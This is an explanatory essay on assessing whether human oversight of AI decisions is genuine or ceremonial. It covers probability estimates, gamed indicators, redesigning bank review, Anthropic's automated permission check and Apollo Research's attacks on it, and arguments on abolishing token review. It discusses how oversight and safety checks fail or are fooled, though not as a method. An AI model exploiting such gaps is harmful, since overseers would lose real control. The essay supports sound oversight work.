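An assessor can combine results by asking how often each result would occur in a ceremonial committee and in a genuine one. In an illustrative set of 1,000 committees like the one under review, 300 are ceremonial and 700 are genuine, so the chance that this committee is ceremonial is 30 percent before any test.

The assessor uses the earlier test with 18 planted errors and a pass mark of 13. Suppose reviewers catch half of all errors in the ceremonial committees, and so fail 95 percent of the time, and 80 percent in the genuine ones, and so fail 13 percent of the time. Then 285 ceremonial committees and 91 genuine ones fail, and the chance that a committee that failed is ceremonial is

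285 / (285 + 91) ≈ 0.76.

The assessor then searches the records for a decision that reviewers reversed and finds none. Suppose this happens in 80 percent of ceremonial committees and 30 percent of genuine ones. Of the committees that failed the test, 228 ceremonial and about 27 genuine ones also have no reversal, so the chance rises to

228 / (228 + 27) ≈ 0.89.

The table gives the chance that the committee is ceremonial for every combination of results.

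| | Reversal on record | No reversal on record |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the planted-error test | 1% | 6% |
| Failed the planted-error test | 47% | 89% |

The test matters more than the record because a ceremonial committee is about 7.3 times as likely as a genuine one to fail the test (95 / 13), but only about 2.7 times as likely to have no reversal on record (80 / 30).

The result also depends on the assessor's starting estimate. With the same two bad results, an assessor who began at 10 percent would end at 68 percent, and one who began at 50 percent would end at 95 percent. Assessors who start from different estimates should therefore publish how much the evidence changed their estimates as well as the final figures.

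The calculation also allows for only two types of committee, but a real committee may catch 65 percent of errors and fit neither. No one has measured how often genuine committees lack a reversal. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that independent evaluations of oversight mechanisms have mostly used simulated conditions, so an assessor has little real data. A range such as "75 to 95 percent" reflects this uncertainty better than a single figure.

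### Bad signs with a common cause

Multiplying the evidence in this way assumes that the two results are independent within each type of committee, which is often false. A genuine committee that was short of staff all year would be more likely both to miss planted errors and to have no reversals on record. If 60 percent rather than 30 percent of the genuine committees that fail the test have no reversals, the final chance falls from 89 percent to 81 percent.

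The error from treating related indicators as independent grows with the number of indicators. Suppose an assessor finds five bad signs in the review software's log: short reviews, unopened files, no notes, no searches and hardly any scrolling. If each sign is 80 percent likely in a ceremonial committee and 30 percent likely in a genuine one, treating them as independent raises the chance that the committee is ceremonial from 30 to 98 percent. But the officers may read the files in another program that the log doesn't cover, which would produce all five signs at once. In that case the five signs are no stronger evidence than one, and the chance is only 53 percent.

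An assessor can avoid most double counting by grouping indicators that come from the same source and counting each group once. If the log gives a bad result, testing reviewers with a planted error or interviewing a refused applicant will usually add more evidence than another figure from the log.

### Condemning a quiet committee or passing a busy one

A committee can work well without any visible disagreement. In the illustration, a committee with no reversals that passes the planted-error test has only a 6 percent chance of being ceremonial. If an assessor judges it ceremonial anyway, the bank will pay to replace a review that works, and some of its best reviewers may leave. Those who remain will learn to refuse loans for show, and sound applicants will be turned down.

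A busy committee can be just as misleading, so *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases alongside correction rates. If an assessor passes a ceremonial committee because it is busy, the bank may give its AI more authority, believing that people are checking it. Refused applicants may also lose legal protections that depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved.

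Which mistake is worse depends on the institution. Let *F* be the cost of condemning a genuine body and *M* the cost of passing a ceremonial one. Condemning it is the better choice if the chance *p* that it is ceremonial satisfies

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose that replacing a working credit committee would waste €400,000, and that leaving a ceremonial one in place until the next assessment would cost €100,000 in bad loans. The bank should then replace the committee only if the chance that it is ceremonial exceeds 80 percent. After the failed test, that chance is 76 percent, so the bank should keep investigating. It should replace the committee once the search for reversals has raised the chance to 89 percent.

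If a hospital passes an ethics board that is only ceremonial, patients could be injured. If the hospital values that harm at €3.6 million and the cost of wrongly condemning the board is again €400,000, the threshold is 10 percent. The starting chance that the board is ceremonial, 30 percent, is already above it, so the hospital should take precautions before the results arrive. A quiet board that passed the test would have a 6 percent chance of being ceremonial, which is still below the threshold.

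The assessor can also find the evidence inconclusive. This is better than guessing if more evidence is coming, but it leaves a possibly ceremonial body in charge in the meantime. An inconclusive verdict should therefore specify a date and the test that would settle the matter.

### Verdicts on part of a committee's work

A single verdict can hide large differences between decisions. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines how public services check their AI systems, points out that oversight depends on which outputs reach the reviewers as well as on how competent the reviewers are. Its experiment was small, used one model and one task, and did not test any reviewers, but the logic holds without it. If an AI sends officers only the loans it is unsure about, and 70 percent of its errors are in loans it is sure about, then officers who catch 80 percent of the errors they see will catch 24 percent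 of all errors.

An assessor might reach these verdicts on an invented credit committee:

| Decision | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lending rules | Members rewrote two of the four rules the AI proposed | Genuine |
| Large loans | Officers caught 15 of 18 planted errors | Genuine for the kinds of error tested |
| Small loans | Officers caught 3 of 18 planted errors | Ceremonial |
| How to measure a business's profit | The AI's advice had an influence of 80 points on a choice the officers wanted to keep | Decided by the AI |
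| Renewals | The AI approves them without sending them to anyone | No human review |

These results should not be averaged. The large loans may be the most important, but officers' careful review of them does not help a small business that the bank wrongly refuses. The published verdict should also name the decisions it covers, so that the bank can't advertise "genuine human oversight" based on one row.

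### How indicators become new forms to copy

A committee that knows what an assessor looks for can supply it. The accounting scholar Michael Power has studied this for decades. His book *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* describes an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, as checks spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) argues that audits change the work they check, because organisations build new records and control systems to give an auditor something to inspect, and in doing so are "made auditable".

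Auditing keeps growing even though academics and practitioners complain that it distorts the work. Power's explanation is that people who repeatedly produce the required records come to treat them as the facts about their performance, even if they know what the records leave out. This is a theoretical model, not a measurement, but it implies that an oversight ritual can grow without anyone setting out to deceive. Power also argues that records can do good, because a value that nobody documents is easy to neglect. For example, a hospital that has to log its near misses may start discussing them.

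Each common indicator is easy to fake. If a bank requires officers to override 2 percent of recommendations, an officer with 1,000 cases needs 20 overrides. If the AI is wrong in 3 percent of cases and the officer picks the 20 at random, they will probably stop no more than one bad loan and refuse about 19 good ones. A timer that disables the "approve" button for eight minutes has little effect on an officer who opens ten files at once. A chair can ask members to take turns objecting before a vote whose result everyone already knows.

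Written reasons are also becoming easier to imitate. An assessor who checks them for facts that the AI's recommendation left out may find many, because the officer asked a second AI to pick some out of the accounts.

An indicator loses value as evidence when ceremonial committees learn to imitate it. In the illustration, 70 percent of genuine committees and 20 percent of ceremonial ones have a reversal on record, so finding one lowers the chance that a committee is ceremonial from 30 to 11 percent. If ceremonial committees learn to arrange reversals and 65 percent of them have one on record, finding one lowers the chance only to 28 percent.

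A public European Union database contains an indicator that seems to have lost its meaning. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large online platforms to report their decisions to remove or restrict content, including whether they used automation. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) analysed 1.58 billion of these reports from eight platforms. In its recent reports, the social network X described 99 percent of its decisions as purely manual and reported no delay for any of them. Nearly all of these decisions concerned synthetic media such as deepfakes, which people can't easily identify in large numbers. On every other platform, short delays went with heavy automation. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) found that even TikTok, the second fastest, acted on the day a post appeared in only 89 percent of cases.

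The 2025 study calls X's pattern implausible and notes that earlier research found contradictions between these reports and X's transparency reports. The study doesn't establish that X was gaming the measure. A default setting in X's reporting software could have filled in the same values, and the database doesn't include the posts. Either way, a regulator who trusted the reports would believe that X's human reviewers were extraordinarily fast.

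The other platforms show that a complete form can contain little information. All eight filled in every required field, but four never used any of the optional ones. On average, platforms gave a vague catch-all category as the type of violation in about 41 percent of recent reports. TikTok filed 12,010 reports, a tiny share of its total, in which it had apparently acted against content before anyone published it. A simple automatic check would have caught them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests auditing decision records for missing fields, but that audit would have found no required fields missing.

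### Making a good result harder to arrange

The simplest defence is to give no notice of the assessment date. If a committee has two weeks to prepare, the assessor will measure its prepared performance rather than how it usually reviews.

Outside testers help only if they don't depend on a good result. A consultant who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to plant easy errors, and the AI's supplier has a reason to leave out its product's worst ones. A regulator or the bank's board could choose and pay the tester, and another group of experts could rate how hard the errors are to catch.

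Changing the tests makes them harder to prepare for. Suppose the assessor has six tests and picks two at random each year. There are 15 possible pairs, so a committee that has prepared for only two tests has about a 7 percent chance of facing exactly those two. The assessor should still repeat one test every year, such as the unaided test with its secret cases, so that results can be compared over time.

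*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring reasons for agreeing with the AI as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of the agreements for rubber-stamping. An assessor could carry out the audit by picking ten recent approvals and asking the officer, without warning, to explain each one from the original documents. A reason drafted by AI wouldn't help the officer much.

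Publishing failures lets outsiders judge a committee by more than its charter. A bank could report that its officers missed 7 of 18 planted errors, and how many of the same 18 outside experts missed. Without the experts' result, the bank could improve its score by making the test easier. It may need to fix a weakness before describing it, so that fraudsters can't use the report as a guide. If the press treats every missed error as a scandal, the bank will prefer not to look for any.

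### Judging a body from outside

Applicants, journalists and researchers usually can't read a committee's logs or plant errors in its files, but they can estimate review times from published totals. If an agency's 12 reviewers each work 1,600 hours a year and together make 150,000 decisions in that time, they have at most 7.7 minutes per decision on average, too little to read a 100-page file in full.

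Software updates offer another way to test whether the AI is making the decisions. If an agency's approval rate jumps from 71 to 83 percent in the week it installs a new AI model, and the applications haven't changed, its decisions are probably following the model. But the agency may have changed its policy in the same week, so the jump needs further investigation before it counts as a finding. A steady approval rate is weaker evidence that people are deciding, because the old and new models may agree.

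Spending and hiring also leave public traces. Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking for contract changes that gradually widen an AI system's role, budgets that no longer match the stated strategy, job advertisements that reveal cuts in safety staff, and a shift in an organisation's language from "AI-assisted" to "AI-driven". Freedom of information requests can produce some of the records, and older records provide a baseline from before the AI arrived. They rate institutional records as easy to obtain but only moderately useful for detection. Nobody has tested their framework on a confirmed loss of control. They accept that only someone with inside access can establish whether a system's role has grown beyond its original limits or whether its justifications survive scrutiny.

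Agencies often publish how many people appeal, but a low number isn't reassuring, just as it wasn't at Cigna. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends checking whether people can actually use the appeal procedure, how long it takes, how often it leads to a correction, and whether a different person re-examines the case. An outsider can learn some of this by interviewing people who were refused.

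### How long a verdict lasts

A verdict applies to a particular group of people working with a particular AI. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that safety assurance has to continue throughout a system's life, with new tests after updates. A new model may make different errors, write more persuasive summaries or produce more cases for the same reviewers.

In the illustration, a committee that has just passed the planted-error test has a 2 percent chance of being ceremonial. Suppose that each major update to the AI carries a 5 percent risk of making a genuine committee ceremonial. After six updates the chance is

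1 − 0.98 × 0.95^6 ≈ 0.28,

or nearly the 30 percent the assessor began with. The 5 percent is a guess, but the example shows why a fixed interval suits some institutions badly. If the bank updates its AI every two months, the result is worth little after a year. If it updates every two years, staff turnover and lost practice will probably matter sooner than the software.

On a reasonable schedule, the bank would plant a few errors throughout the year, test reviewers' unaided skill annually, and re-decide a sample of cases after each major update. It would check the reviewers' powers again whenever it changes their targets, the software's default settings or the procedure for refusals. It should also run a new test after a sharp rise in the caseload or the departure of several experienced officers.

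The planted errors need updating as well. If an older model often missed lawsuits and the new one misreads foreign accounts, officers who have learned to look for missing lawsuits will do well on the old test and may overlook the new problem. The assessor should therefore add new errors after each model update and keep some old ones for comparison.

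## What to do when oversight turns out to be ceremonial

A bank that finds one of its reviews is ceremonial can restore the reviewers' control, openly replace them with something that works better, or remove the step. It can choose differently for different decisions. The worst response is to leave the step unchanged and still call it a safeguard, because customers and regulators will rely on a check that the bank knows doesn't work.

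Some popular remedies change very little. Pritchett and colleagues list what governments and donors usually do when an organisation can't carry out a policy: write a better policy, train the staff, shelter one project with its own people and money, or spend more on the same organisation. Each is easy to defend, but training doesn't help a reviewer who has two minutes per case, and a new policy may only add to the work. A sheltered team of the bank's best officers might review well, but the bank could never afford such a team in every branch.

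### Starting from a failure

*Escaping Capability Traps through Problem-Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2012) proposes instead that people start from a specific failure they recognise themselves, try small changes, and learn from each one before choosing the next. They judge a change by whether the organisation does its job better, even if the result looks nothing like accepted best practice.

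Their main example is a government that buys school textbooks. An official says the problem is that the country has no law requiring competitive bidding. Colleagues ask why that matters, up to five times, until the official describes a failure that people outside the ministry would notice. The textbooks cost 30 percent more than in neighbouring countries and have arrived a month late two years in a row. Possible causes include the education ministry specifying its order too late and the government having no record of late deliveries to use against the supplier.

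A cheap first step would be to send people to a few districts for a month to record when the books arrive. The government might end up keeping its supplier, because the country has no other, and asking communities to inspect the deliveries. Donors who expect competitive bidding would give this arrangement a lower rating, but the books might arrive on time.

The method also needs both front-line workers and leaders. The workers often know what is wrong but can't change it, and the leaders who could change it may be comfortable with things as they are. At a bank, for example, the reviewers know which files they never open, but only a senior manager can reduce their caseload.

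The 2012 paper builds on earlier research and doesn't test the method against an alternative. In the acknowledgements of *Building State Capability*, the same researchers say the method is no "silver bullet". Review teams still have a good reason to try changes one at a time, because sensible ideas can fail. For example, physicians who had to form their own view before seeing the AI's did no better overall.

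### From 400 approvals a day to 15

Suppose an AI agent at a bank proposes 400 changes a day to customers' accounts, from corrected addresses to new payment details, and two reviewers approve them. One approved change sends €20,000 to a fraudster. The reviewers had seen only the AI's summary, because their combined 14 working hours a day left about two minutes per change. They had so many changes to review because the bank's policy required a person to approve every one, and nobody had worked out which could do serious damage.

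The bank first plants 60 errors, and the reviewers catch six. It then sends the reviewers only the 15 changes a day that could cost the most. The other 385 take effect without review, and the bank makes sure it can reverse them. The table shows how the next few months might go.

| Round | What the bank changes | Cases a day | Minutes per case | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing | 400 | 2 | 6 of 60 |
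| 1 | People review only the costliest changes | 15 | 56 | 18 of 30 |
| 2 | The screen shows the original documents first | 15 | 56 | 23 of 30 |
| 3 | The caseload doubles | 30 | 28 | 22 of 30 |
| 4 | The caseload doubles again | 60 | 14 | 13 of 30 |

After the fourth round, the bank should go back to 30 cases a day. It avoids premature load bearing by adding cases only while the catch rate holds up. The rise from 10 to 60 percent in the first round is too large to be chance, and the drop in the fourth probably is too, but the gain in the second could easily be luck. At one planted error a day, each round takes six weeks. Some of the first improvement may come from the test itself, since planted errors make up a much larger share of 15 cases than of 400.

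The catch rate alone doesn't show whether the bank is better off, because nobody now reviews 385 of the changes. Suppose the AI makes eight errors a day. One is among the 15 costliest changes and would lose €20,000, and the other seven would lose €200 each. At the start, the reviewers miss 90 percent of all errors, so the expected daily loss is

0.9 × (€20,000 + 7 × €200) = €19,260.

In the first round, they miss 40 percent of the costly errors and the bank loses money on all the small ones:

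0.4 × €20,000 + 7 × €200 = €9,400.

The reviewers now catch 0.6 errors a day instead of 0.8, but the loss falls by about half. A manager who counted only their corrections would think the change had made review worse.

If the AI picks the 15 cases and leaves half of the costly errors among the other 385, the expected loss rises to €15,400. The reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the changes that normally skip review.

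The biggest obstacle may be how the change looks. Pritchett and colleagues observe that matching an organisation's tasks to what it can actually do is often unattractive, both to professionals and as a matter of principle. A bank that announces that people will review 15 changes instead of 400 will seem to be weakening its oversight, and in some fields the law may require a person to approve every case. A senior manager has to authorise the trial and be ready to publish the catch rates from before and after it.

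### Replacing people with an automated check

Anthropic chose to replace human approval of commands in Claude Code with an automated check. It explained in March 2026 that users tired of approving commands could already isolate the agent in a sandbox, which takes work to set up for each new capability, or turn off the permission prompts altogether. The automated check therefore often replaced no review at all rather than careful human review.

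Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* states that a second model "reviews actions instead of you". This check is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks one, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking for manual approval. Anthropic made the check the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026 and announced in October that it would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

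Besides the trial with planted commands, Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that used either manual approval or the automated check. Its safety system had flagged these sessions for review, and they came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live company database. Harm of at least level 7 that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of sessions with the automated check. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested.

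These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety system had flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions but one in 300 automated ones, the same percentages would mean about six harmful sessions per 100,000 under manual approval and eight under the automated check. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates or the number of sessions, so readers can't rule out that harmful sessions were more common under the automated check.

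People also choose when to use each mode. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's collection of customer stories, an engineer at the software company Gusto describes turning off the automated check for work on live infrastructure and verifying each action by hand. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm simply because people use them for more dangerous work. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the check prevents harm. The planted-command trial is much better evidence because people and the program judged the same commands.

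The check makes mistakes too. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, and Anthropic used some of them to improve it. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks then fell from 12 to 7 percent. These attacks were deliberately difficult, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary use. At Gusto, the check blocked something in about 10 percent of sessions. Gusto takes this as a sign that the check is effective, but some of the blocks may have been false alarms.

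Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, had earlier built a similar prototype, in which a small model approved the routine 90 percent of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. With 400 actions a day, that would leave 40 for people to review. An organisation can therefore replace human review of most actions with a model in order to restore meaningful human review of the rest.

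An organisation that replaces its reviewers should test the program with the same planted errors, publish its misses and false alarms, and stop describing the process as human review. It should also decide who is responsible when the program misses an error. The Gusto engineer says "you're still responsible for what happens", which is fair to someone who can choose the mode and knows the risks, but would be unfair to a clerk whose employer had made both decisions.

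### Whether replacement completes the transfer of control

Replacing human reviewers with a program may worsen the loss of skill that began with ceremonial review. Even the reviewers who missed most errors saw the cases. Once a program takes over, nobody practises, and eventually nobody may be able to tell whether the program is any good. If the same company supplies the agent and the check, both may miss the same errors. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes a related risk, that suppliers of AI systems could gain leverage over the government agencies that depend on them. Caputo recommends that agencies insist on the right to audit these systems, make it possible to switch supplier, and keep staff who can evaluate the technology.

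For decisions like the 400 account changes, this worry is a reason to keep testing people and programs, but a weak reason to keep a ceremonial sign-off, because reviewers who miss 90 percent of errors have little control left to transfer. The worry is much stronger for a city council. A program can check whether a command matches what the user asked for, but it can't settle what residents should want, so it can't replace the council's judgement.

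Caputo also argues that AI could give people more control over government than they have had for a century. As agencies took on technical subjects such as railway rates and air pollution, courts could no longer judge whether the agencies' conclusions were right, so they checked procedures instead, such as whether an agency had kept a record and given reasons. These requirements accumulated. Changing one number in the US standard for fine particles in the air recently took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation.

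AI could make such a record much easier to question. A legislator's staff might ask an AI which assumptions an agency's conclusion depends on, and learn that the benefits exceed the costs only if future harms are assigned a particular value. For the AI systems that agencies use themselves, Caputo proposes a dossier documenting each system's purpose, data, tests and monitoring. It would also record whether human reviewers have discretion and whether they use it. Under the proposal, courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly.

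Caputo's proposal could make human oversight more substantive if the people in charge use AI to ask questions they couldn't have asked before. But a court that only confirms that an audit took place is again checking procedure, and an agency could produce a tidy dossier for a bad system. The proposal would be stronger if auditors had to plant errors and publish the share that were caught. Caputo thinks agencies could start on the dossier now, but considers direct verification of an AI's reasoning more speculative. Agencies could also design an AI interface to favour the outcome they want, so Caputo suggests requiring it to present credible alternatives and the best arguments for them.

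### The case for abolishing the step

Ceremonial review can be worse than useless. Ben Green examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, others emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and a few require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that people mostly can't provide the promised protection. They often follow an algorithm's wrong advice, and when they overrule it, they often make the decision worse. Requiring human oversight then makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt.

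In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a program's risk scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that must not change any is useless. The court relied on the judge's discretion and so avoided deciding whether the score was good enough to use at all.

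A human step can also move blame away from the people who chose the system. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, the police chief said, "it wasn't facial recognition that failed. What failed was a horrible investigation". The investigation was poor, but according to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

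*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident, despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the instrument they relied on misled them. Managers had also left a recurring fault in the water filters unrepaired for weeks. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error. The operators did make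 serious mistakes, but Elish points out how little attention went to the people who had designed and managed the plant.

The bank's two reviewers are in a similar position. If another €20,000 goes to a fraudster, their names will be on the approval, although nobody could have checked 400 changes properly. Abolishing the step would protect them, save 14 hours of work a day and leave responsibility with the managers who decided to use the AI. Abolishing a step makes most sense where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, or where another check already catches them.

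Green recommends that agencies have to show in advance that an algorithm suits the decision and that people can actually oversee it. The public or an elected body should then approve its use. If officials would need to overrule an algorithm constantly, the agency should improve it or stop using it. Abolishing ceremonial oversight can therefore mean withdrawing the AI, and Green doesn't recommend simply removing the reviewer and letting the algorithm run. Green would by default leave decisions that need a lot of individual judgement to people, and would give even a reliable algorithm a role only if research shows that it helps.

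Green's evidence comes mostly from older risk scores and experiments, and some of it is more encouraging. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But whether people can oversee a system has to be tested case by case, and the Allegheny result is little reason to trust oversight by a body that has already failed such a test.

### What a formal step can preserve

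Even an empty oversight step may be worth keeping because it could become real oversight. It can preserve a person's right to have somebody reconsider a decision, a record of who approved what, and an office with the legal power to reject a decision.

The argument from rights is weaker than it looks, because a token signature may help an organisation avoid the European rules that protect people from fully automated decisions. Green adds that a right to ask for human review helps only people who know about it and are able to make the effort, usually after the harm has happened. An organisation that ends routine sign-off should therefore keep an appeal to a person with the time and authority to change the result, and tell everyone affected how to appeal.

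A record is useful when something goes wrong, but software can log an action without a person's signature. The signature adds a name to the record, which helps only if that person had real control.

The best reason to keep the step is that legal authority is hard to get back. Caputo describes how the Interstate Commerce Commission lost its function and later regained it. Congress created the commission in 1887 to stop railways from charging unfair rates. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not given it the power to set rates, and court defeats left it "a mere collector of data". But the commission survived, with its staff and its information about the railways, and in 1906 and 1910 Congress gave it explicit power over rates. Restoring an existing regulator was probably easier than creating a new one.

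The commission had lost its powers, whereas a ceremonial board usually still has powers but no longer uses them well. One success is also weak evidence of how many ceremonial bodies recover. Still, a hospital that dissolves its ethics board may need a new law or years of negotiation to recreate it, while an existing board can ask for the original study plans at its next meeting.

An institution can keep this possibility open without pretending that the step works. The bank could end routine approval of the 385 smaller changes but let its reviewers examine any of them, with access to the original documents and the power to stop the AI. It should tell customers and regulators that people no longer check these changes individually, and stop holding reviewers responsible for cases they never saw. The reviewers would need regular practice, perhaps by examining ten randomly chosen changes a week,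 so that they can still review changes properly when the AI begins to fail.
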